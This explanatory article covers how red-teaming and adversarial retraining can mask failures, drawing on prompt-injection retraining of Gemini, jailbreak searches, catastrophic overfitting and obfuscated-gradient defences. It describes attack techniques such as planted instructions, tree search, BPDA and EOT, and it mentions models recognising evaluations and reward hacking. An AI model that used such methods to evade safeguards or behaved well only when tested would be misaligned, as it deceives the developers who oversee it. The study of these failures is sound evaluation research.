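# When red-teaming and retraining hide a model's failures instead of removing them

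## How red-teaming and retraining works, and how its results can mislead

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. In artificial intelligence, it means searching for inputs that make a model do something its developer has forbidden, such as giving instructions for a weapon or forwarding a user's private email to a stranger. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then train the model on the inputs that worked and attack it again. If fewer attacks succeed the second time, they report that the model is more robust.

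This loop, the red-team-and-retrain pipeline, does repair real faults. But the failure rate it produces measures only how often a particular attack or test succeeded. That rate can fall because the attack or test no longer finds faults that are still there, which is called masking. Researchers working on image classifiers encountered masking years before ChatGPT, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

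### The pipeline, step by step

A developer first decides what counts as a failure, which is harder than it looks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-read ten requests from an earlier benchmark's category of forbidden political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

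Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the next step, the search for failures, which people had mostly done by hand. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier trained to spot offensive text labelled the answers. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writer for drawing offensive replies. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". A developer who retrained the chatbot on those failures would mostly have fixed its answers to questions about being invisible. Perez and colleagues also warned that a flawed classifier can miss a whole kind of bad output, leaving it out of the count.

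*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly complete account of how Google DeepMind retrained Gemini. The team generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, planted malicious instructions in the material the model would read, and kept the instructions that worked. For each successful attack, they produced a corrected response in which the model does what the user asked and ignores the planted text. They then trained Gemini further on the attacks paired with these responses, and also used reinforcement learning, which needs no corrected response.

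OpenAI now runs the loop at a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against a population of defending models, with roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. They used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. They trained an attacker because collections of attacks from people and simpler programs are small, and models "can quickly overfit to the specific attack patterns" in them.

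Last, the developer measures the model again. This includes measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, separately from resistance to attacks, because a model that refused everything would resist every attack. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refuses more.

### What the attack success rate counts

The attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that get the forbidden result, or the share of target behaviours for which at least one attempt does. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and 392 attempts, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods. One method drew 392 replies per request and scored 89%, while the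 other drew one and scored 31%, so it is hard to know what to conclude from the scores. A developer who allowed hundreds of attempts per behaviour before retraining and only one afterwards could report a near-total fix even if the retraining had changed nothing. Both measures are in current use, and Wallace and colleagues report the share of test cases with at least one success in one experiment and the average over attempts in another.

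The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an output is a failure, also makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true failure rate, $t$ the share of real failures that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate will average $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two. Retraining often changes the style of a model's answers, so a model's measured failure rate could plausibly change after retraining even if its true rate stays the same.

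### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

The mathematics of the pipeline comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and deliberately, so that the model gets it wrong. In the classic case a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of a defence against such inputs as

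$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all the images the model may meet. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes to an image, such as all those that move no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation searches for the worst allowed change to each image, given the current weights. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. Training on inputs chosen to make the model fail is called adversarial training. It closely matches the pipeline, with red-teaming as the inner search and retraining as the outer step.

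Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so everything depends on the approximation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a cheap one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full allowance in the harmful direction, once:

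$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

A single large step works well only if the loss keeps rising in the same direction all the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption. It takes a small step of size $\alpha$, computes the gradient afresh at the new point, and repeats. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back to it:

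$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, estimate that adversarial training with $N$ PGD steps takes about $N$ times as long as ordinary training, which gives developers a reason to search less thoroughly.

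Every such search, hard or lazy, errs in the same direction. Write $V(\theta)$ for the share of cases in which some allowed input makes the model fail, and $A(\theta)$ for the share in which a given attack finds one. As long as the judge raises no false alarms,

$$A(\theta) \le V(\theta)$$

Developers measure $A$, but the quantity they care about is $V$. Retraining can greatly reduce $A$ while barely changing $V$, and developers can't detect this by measuring $A$ alone.

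The first FGSM results gave an early hint of the gap. Adversarial training cut a digit-recognising network's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Goodfellow and colleagues tested the retrained network on inputs crafted on the original one, it got 19.6% wrong. If both sets of inputs kept to the same pixel limit, the retrained network's worst-case error was at least 19.6%, and its own gradient produced a weaker attack than the original network's gradient did. The difference is small but in the wrong direction, because an attacker with full access to the retrained network should never do worse than one who uses inputs crafted on another network.

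The formula applies only loosely to language models. Text can't be changed in small continuous steps, and $\mathcal{S}$ has no clear boundary because it may include anything a user can type. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) still found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable, and recommended reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers instead. Because the inner search is this rough, the gap between $A$ and $V$ can be larger than it was for images.

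### What attackers want, see and adapt to

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two recurring kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's intent. Some authors also use the term "direct" prompt injection when the hostile text comes from the user. The difference matters for testing. As Shi and colleagues point out, a model that never writes anything offensive may still obey a planted instruction to forward a document, because the instruction looks legitimate.

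Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places a range of "gray-box" attacks in between. In practice, the most common intermediate case is an attacker who also sees the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. Few outsiders have the weights of a commercial model, but testers still run white-box attacks to learn how badly the model could fail. An attacker without the target model's weights can also use a transfer attack, which means crafting an input on one model and using it against another.

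The most important distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack existed before the defence, and testers reuse it unchanged. An adaptive attack is designed and tuned against the particular defence under test.

Testing a retrained model only on old attacks can overstate its robustness, as results from Gemini show. Shi and colleagues had 1,799 prompts with planted instructions optimised against Gemini 2.0, where they succeeded 92% of the time. On the retrained Gemini 2.5, the same prompts succeeded 18% of the time. The team then ran their attacks afresh against Gemini 2.5. The strongest, a search that branches and refines its attempts, succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario, compared with 100% against the older model, and 53.6% of the time in an email scenario, compared with 99.8%. The old and new results are not directly comparable, because the old prompts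 covered five tools and each new figure is for the best attack in a single scenario. The larger improvement against the new attacks was in the email scenario, and the training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The team wrote that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without these adaptive tests.

Newer models show a milder version of the same gap. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests put to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Static disguises of the requests hardly worked any more, but a tree search like the one used on Gemini succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests.

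### Why a rate might fall

Suppose a developer retrains a model and the attack success rate drops from 40% to 1%. At least five explanations fit:

- The flaw is gone. Inputs that produce the forbidden behaviour have become rare or have ceased to exist, so $V$ itself has fallen.
- The attack got weaker. It used to lead to harmful inputs, and training has changed the model so that it no longer does. Wong and colleagues trained one network on FGSM inputs that classified 85% of ordinary images correctly and none of the images that PGD had altered. Some defences spoil the search by their design, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients.
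- The test is too weak. It has too few tries, too little computing power or a judge that overlooks failures, and would miss most of the flaw in any reasonably defended model. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, where the original tests had mostly reported rates near zero.
- Training has blocked only the attacks it included. A fresh attack, or an old one in new words, still works.
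- The model recognises the test. It behaves well when the input looks like an evaluation and differently otherwise. The recognition itself goes by the name of evaluation awareness.

A retrained model may have lost part of the flaw and also learned the phrases that appear most often in the test. Some of the improvement is then real, but a single score can't show how much.

### Two models with the same score

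In this invented example, two models each receive 1,000 forbidden requests, and their developers retrain both on the failures. The figures are the number of requests each model fails on.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining, old attack | 400 | 400 |
| After retraining, old attack | 10 | 10 |
| After retraining, adaptive attack | 60 | 900 |

Both models' failure rates fell from 40% to 1% under the old attack, so that test can't distinguish them, even with more care or more requests. With 10 failures in 1,000 requests, the 95% interval is already narrow, at about 0.5% to 1.8%, but it describes only how the models respond to the old attack. Only the last row shows that one developer's model has few failures left to find and the other's fails nine times in ten.

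The 900 doesn't show that retraining made model B worse, even though it exceeds the original 400, because the 400 came from a weaker attack. To learn what retraining did, the developers would also have to tune an attack against each original model. If that attack had broken 900 requests on both, then retraining removed nearly all the failures it could find in model A but did not detectably reduce them in model B. The 60 is also a lower bound, and a better attacker might raise it.

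## How training can weaken the attack instead of fixing the flaw

Adversarial training usually generates new attacks from the model as it trains. FGSM, for example, perturbs inputs using the model's own gradient. Every weight update therefore changes both how well the model handles a given input and which inputs the attack will produce next. Either change can lower the training loss, but if the loss falls only because the attacks have become weaker, the model is no more robust than before.

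### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, worked out what follows when a one-step attack replaces the inner maximisation. The min-max objective turns into

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L\big(\theta,\, x_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ is the input that FGSM produces from the current weights. The maximum has gone. A sufficiently flexible network can bring this quantity close to zero by being robust, so that even the worst allowed change does little harm:

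$$L\big(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}(\theta), y\big) \approx \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

It can also do so with a loss that curves sharply around each image. FGSM treats the loss as a straight line, so its single step lands somewhere harmless while much worse inputs remain within the limit:

$$L\big(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}(\theta), y\big) \ll \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

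Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. Both it and the robust network are global minima of the objective the developer is actually training on, so a low training loss is not evidence for one over the other.

The degenerate network weakens the attack rather than just memorising it. If it had only memorised FGSM inputs, the inputs crafted on it would still fool other networks. Tramèr and colleagues found that these inputs had become less effective. Inputs crafted on an ordinary Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, made a different, undefended network err 39.2% of the time, compared with 31.1% for inputs crafted on an adversarially trained Inception v3. Training on more attacks may help a developer improve a model that has memorised them, but if the model weakens the attack, running the same attack again will only produce more easy training examples.

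The same paper compares the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designer did not intend. The comparison fits fairly well, because the designer wanted a low loss on the worst input, but the formal objective was the loss on the input that FGSM finds, and training lowered that loss. The network doesn't need a goal of its own for this to happen, since gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss.

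### The evidence from ImageNet

Although a degenerate minimum exists, training may not end up near it. To find out whether it does, Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network that their co-author Alexey Kurakin had earlier trained with other colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. The attack used in training took one step towards the category to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Kurakin's earlier team had concluded that the network's robustness to such attacks should extend to attackers who could not see its weights.

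After training, Inception v3 made more errors on one-step attacks crafted with another network than on those crafted with its own weights. The attack using its own weights made an ordinary Inception v3 err on 69.6% of images and the trained one on 26.6%. Since the trained network already misclassified 22.0% of unaltered photographs, the attack seemed to add less than five percentage points. But the trained network erred on 36.3% of images crafted with another network, Inception v4. An attacker who knew nothing about the network therefore added about three times as many errors as one who had its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network had shown the same reversal, but the gap was small enough to overlook.

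Three further measurements support the degenerate minimum as the explanation:

- On the ordinary network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a many-step attack found. On the trained network it reached 7%.
- The cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step changes fell from 0.13 to 0.02. A value of 1 means that two changes point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated.
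- The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Had the loss merely become flat around each image, the gradient would have shrunk.

The one-step attack was a poor substitute for the maximum even before training made it worse. The starting similarity was only 0.13, and the attack achieved only 19% of the available loss.

The most convincing result came from a very small change to the attack. Tramèr and colleagues spent half of the allowed change on a step in a random direction, computed the gradient at the new point, and spent the other half following it. This raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that followed the gradient for both steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's gradient. On the ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps worked better, producing 86.3% error compared with 80.0% for the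 attack with a random first step.

### The mechanism in one dimension

A single pixel is enough to reproduce the effect. Let $d$ be the change to that pixel, anywhere from $-1$ to $1$, and suppose that after training the loss is

$$L(d) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - 0.1d & \text{for } d \le 0.1 \\ 0.09 + 3(d-0.1) & \text{for } d > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

At $d=0$ the loss slopes gently downwards to the right, so a one-step attack goes left. A step of size 1 takes it to $d=-1$, where the loss is 0.2. The true maximum is 2.79, at $d=1$. The attacker gets no hint that anything is wrong, because the attack found the same loss of 0.2 that the slope at zero predicted.

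Training needs to change very little to produce this. Suppose the loss originally turned upwards at $d=-0.1$ instead of $d=0.1$, with the same two slopes. The attack would have gone right and immediately found the worst change, with a loss of 3.41. Moving the turning point by 0.2 cuts the measured loss by 94% but the true maximum by only 18%. It also lowers the loss on the unaltered pixel from 0.41 to 0.1, so a developer who checks ordinary performance sees an improvement too.

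Taking many small steps from zero does not help, because the loss keeps rising to the left-hand edge and each step moves that way. Random starts help because any start above 0.1 leads right, to the maximum. Those starts cover 0.9 of a range of length 2, so one uniformly random start succeeds with probability 0.45, and at least one of ten succeeds with probability $1-0.55^{10}$, or 99.7%. An input crafted on another model whose loss slopes upwards to the right at zero would also reach $d=1$, because the attacker never uses the target model's misleading slope.

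Even a small real image, with 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, has 3,072 values to change, and the share of starting points that lead to a successful attack could be far below 0.45. If that share were one in 10,000, an attack with ten random starts would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In the ImageNet experiment, Tramèr and colleagues examined a network after training had finished. Later researchers watched the failure during training and found that it happens abruptly. Within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under a strong attack falls to zero, while the network keeps resisting the attack it trains on. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They worked with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. The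 accuracies below are for networks trained on different attacks and all tested with the same 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| One step of 8, from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| One step of 10, from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
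| One step of 16, from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| One step of 8, from zero, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 min |
| One step of 16, from a random start, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 9 min |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Starting the attack from a random point during training gave the network a good deal of robustness, where without it the network had none. The benefit vanished with a step size of 16, because a step that large moves every value to the edge of the allowed range wherever it started. The network with the best accuracy on unaltered images had no robustness at all.

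Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Before the collapse, the training attack, FGSM, was nearly as strong as PGD, since the average loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that robustness had doubled, when in fact the model had lost it.

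They also measured how much the gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random point nearby. This gradient alignment would be 1 if the loss were linear across the allowed range. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch. The same thing can happen in shallow networks. In a network with a single layer of four filters, one filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In larger networks, they could not trace the low alignment to particular filters.

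### Why the collapse happens

Wong and colleagues suspected that the problem was a lack of variety in the training inputs, because training from a zero start almost never includes a change smaller than the full allowance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD inputs with each value forced to the edge of its range. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so that sort of variety can't be essential. They argued that a random start helps mainly because it makes the average change shorter, and a straight line fits the loss better over short distances. In support of this, FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness reached 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start, when they stopped both runs early.

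Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, checked robustness every ten batches instead of every epoch. They found that even in a successful run with random starts, it collapsed and then recovered within a few batches, which earlier work had missed. They think the random start gives the attack another chance to find a harmful direction, and once it does, the network quickly regains its robustness. But the network doesn't always recover. Of 25 runs planned for 100 epochs, none got past epoch 70 without a lasting collapse.

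Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that after a collapse, small steps in the FGSM direction did more harm than large ones. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, call this pattern "epsilon overfitting". Their collapsed network had trained on changes of size 8. It resisted FGSM at size 6 but was much less accurate at size 2. The network had fitted the points where the training attack lands, but little of the space between those points and the original inputs. Collapse does not always follow this pattern. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network against a single step of DeepFool, an attack that aims for the nearest decision boundary. That network collapsed too, but there the attack failed because its changes had become too small.

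Several explanations concern the training process. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) point to FGSM's use of the gradient's sign. A tiny update can flip the sign of a gradient value close to zero, which reverses the full-size change to that pixel and can cause a large jump in the weights. When they set the smallest gradient values to zero, the collapse did not occur in their CIFAR-10 tests.

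*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the one-step change to the trigger of a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a model give a set answer. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change, so the change can carry information about that label, and a network can learn to use it. This would explain why a collapsed network is sometimes more accurate on attacked images than on the originals. If the attack were only useless, the two accuracies would be about equal. This explanation also makes the collapse look more like memorising than Tramèr and colleagues' account does. Probably the gradient stops leading to harmful inputs and the network also uses the label information that the attack adds to the images.

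Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, offers an explanation for why training doesn't correct the problem. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. In one such interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level while the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Because the loss differs so little, gradient descent does almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan's measurements support this explanation for the networks tested, but the accompanying mathematics is informal and doesn't establish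 what causes the drift in the first place.

### What the remedies achieve

The direct remedy is a better search. Searching with seven steps gave the highest robust accuracy in Wong and colleagues' comparison but took more than five times as long. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD training still collapsed, though at larger limits than FGSM training. Random starts extended the range in which FGSM training works from changes of 6 to changes of 9, but at 10 robust accuracy was zero again. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that a variant with stronger noise also collapses once the limit is large enough. A penalty that keeps gradients aligned prevented collapse at every limit Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32, but it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

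Training against a weak attack does not always do harm. For small digit-recognising networks, Wong and colleagues computed the exact percentage of images that were safe from every allowed change. With a small limit on the changes, it was 96.8% after one-step training with random starts and 96.7% after PGD training. One-step training had therefore produced real robustness in this case, which attacks alone could not have proved.

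Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which other networks with fixed weights supply some of the adversarial inputs. Updates to the network being trained can't weaken those attacks. With three such networks, Inception v3's worst error across 20 transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but its error on its own one-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. The second figure alone would have made the method look like a failure. Part of the rise came from seeing fewer one-step attacks of this kind in training, but the attack had also regained strength, reaching 18% of the many-step loss instead of 7%.

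The new networks did better mainly against attackers without access to the weights. Against white-box attacks with a random first step or many steps, they did about as badly as the old network. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers a future black-box attacker only if that attacker is not much stronger than the ones in training.

Developers can also watch for the collapse and intervene. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly fell. This preserved some robustness, but accuracy on unaltered images was about 15 percentage points lower. Li and colleagues instead continued training, switching to PGD for a few batches until the network recovered. Pan reset the weights to their running average and reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, nearly matching the 50.49%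 of the best many-step method in the comparison. Resetting works only if the average is robust, and in plain FGSM training it isn't, because it drifts along with the weights.

All three methods can fail through masking, because they rely on an attack strong enough to detect the collapse. While ten-step PGD was defeating Pan's network, robust accuracy measured with a three-step version using small steps had risen to 86%. One of Pan's runs without resets even kept a high score under ten-step PGD on the validation images, although it had lost its robustness on the test images. Pan found no collapse in four CIFAR-10 runs with the reset, but acknowledges that with only four runs, the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%.

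### What the argument needs from a language model

Very little in the argument depends on images. For it to apply, the attacks must be generated using the model being trained, so that an update can weaken them, and the search for attacks must be weak enough that disrupting it is easier than removing the flaw. A fixed list of prompts does not meet the first condition because training can't weaken the prompts, though the model may still fail to generalise from them.

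Continuous adversarial training meets the condition most clearly. Searching over words is slow, so developers use the gradients of the model in training to search over embeddings, the vectors of numbers that stand for words inside the model. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves that, for a simplified language model on a regression task, training against larger changes to the embeddings gives a better guarantee against attacks made of ordinary tokens. This is a reason to expect real robustness, but it is unclear how much carries over to a full-size model trained with an imperfect search. The guarantee also depends on the matrix of embeddings, which suggests a possible loophole. If the attack can move each vector only a fixed distance, then training that spreads the vectors further apart would weaken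 the attack, even if the model answered every prompt as before. This is conjecture, and a developer could close the loophole by keeping the embeddings fixed.

Self-play could weaken the attack in a different way. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single language model plays both attacker and defender, so any update that improves the defence also changes the attacker. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports that, over 500 episodes with one open-weight model, the average cosine similarity between the attacker's and the defender's updates was about −0.008. The negative sign means that improving the defender makes the attacker slightly worse, as expected if the two roles conflict. But the effect is tiny, and giving each role its own small set of added weights removes it. Sharing weights also didn't visibly impoverish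 the attacks in the 2025 experiments, where self-play produced more varied attacks than training the attacker alone.

Using separate models does not fully remove the dependence. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender in turns, and compares the setup to generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and another tries to spot them. Tramèr and colleagues had already warned that such a pair would need careful tuning, because either side could overpower the other and produce a similar degenerate result. Although the two models no longer share weights, the defender still determines which attacks earn a reward. If nearly every attack fails, the attacker has almost nothing to learn from, and a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacker has stopped improving.

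OpenAI's GPT-Red shows that training does not always weaken the attack. Wallace and colleagues found that their attacker kept improving throughout self-play. They started with one defender, and switching to several at once made the attacks more diverse. This resembles ensemble adversarial training in that no single defender determines what the attacks look like.

An attacker can also get worse when the defender doesn't change. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one attacker against a defender that learned alongside it and another against a frozen defender. After twelve rounds, the attacker facing the frozen defender scored 0.496 on a measure of how much of its original diversity it had kept, while the other scored 0.891. The attacks seem to narrow because only successes are rewarded, which pushes the attacker towards whatever has already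 worked. A developer who sees attacks become repetitive during training therefore can't attribute this to the defender without a similar comparison.

None of these experiments was designed to find a degenerate minimum in a language model, so the case for one rests on the mechanism and on results from image models. Exchanging inputs between networks, as Tramèr and colleagues did, would be a fairly direct way to look for one. A developer could run the same attack afresh on the original model and the retrained one, then test both sets of prompts on a third model that had no part in the training. If the prompts found on the retrained model were much less effective on the third model than those found on the original, that would suggest that training had weakened the attack. The result would not be conclusive, because prompts tuned to one language model often fail on another for unrelated reasons.

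## Defences that hid the gradient from the attacker

One-step adversarial training can make a network's gradient useless to an attacker without anyone intending it. Other defences for image classifiers had the same effect because they added a step, before or inside the network, through which an attacker could not compute a helpful gradient. Some designers intended this, while others did it by accident in pursuit of a different idea. Many of these defences resisted the standard attacks of their day, then failed when evaluators found ways to recover the gradient.

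### Where the term comes from

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explain the problem with a thought experiment. A classifier looks at a picture and outputs 99.9% "airplane" and 0.1% "cat". Small changes to the picture move these probabilities slightly, so an attacker can see which changes help. Suppose the developer then makes the classifier output only the most likely label. Small changes no longer affect the output, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the attacker. But the classifier still mistakes all the same pictures for cats. The attacker can find such pictures with a transfer attack, using the gradient of a substitute model.

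Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. They also showed that an attacker can fool a model using only the labels it returns. They had Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services each train a classifier on handwritten digits, then sent each classifier 800 queries. They trained a substitute model on the returned labels and used it to craft FGSM inputs. Amazon's classifier got 96.2% of these inputs wrong and Google's 88.9%, although both were about 92% accurate on ordinary digits.

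*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that a transfer attack can evade any defence that hampers the search for adversarial examples without correcting the wrong predictions. In practice, this is too optimistic. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% robustness or less. To test such claims, evaluators needed a usable gradient for the defended model itself.

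In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) worked out how an attacker could get a usable gradient from defences that hide it. They use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that necessarily results from how a defence is built, and they distinguish three types by cause.

### Shattered gradients

To compute a gradient, an attacker first runs the image forward through the network to get the output. A backward pass then multiplies the slopes of the layers together, from the output back to the image, to find how each pixel affects the loss. If one layer has no usable slope, the whole product is unusable. Athalye and colleagues call the gradient shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, for instance because the defence rounds pixel values or compresses the image as a JPEG.

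Their remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence cleans each image with a function $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$. Cleaning should leave an image looking much the same, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the slope of $g$ is roughly 1. For an image $\hat{x}$, this gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the image through the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and treats it as the gradient at the original image.

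If a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest 0.1 and the loss is three times the rounded value, a pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5 and the loss is 1.5. Tiny changes to the pixel still give 0.5, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA gives a slope of 3 instead, so the attacker raises the pixel. Once it passes 0.55, it rounds to 0.6 and the loss jumps to 1.8.

Any differentiable function close to the troublesome layer may work as the stand-in, not just the identity, provided that the attacker uses it only on the backward pass. An attacker who also uses it on the forward pass is attacking a different model, and Athalye and colleagues found that doing so made their attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because each step follows a slightly wrong gradient.

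Limited precision in computer arithmetic can also shatter gradients. The classifiers for voting data in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) were often so confident that their outputs rounded to exactly 1 for one answer and 0 for the other, which made the computed gradients zero. Changing the attack's loss function solved the problem.

### Stochastic gradients

Some defences make random choices each time they process an image. One of them enlarges a 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size below 331, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. There are 12,528 possible layouts, and a change that fools the classifier in one may fail in another.

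Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients. The attacker can estimate that average from $n$ random draws at each step, without going through all 12,528 layouts.

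The designers of the resizing defence tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of layouts and dismissed an attack over more layouts as "computationally impossible". Their attack overfitted to those few layouts, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy on images that it had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to reduce that accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

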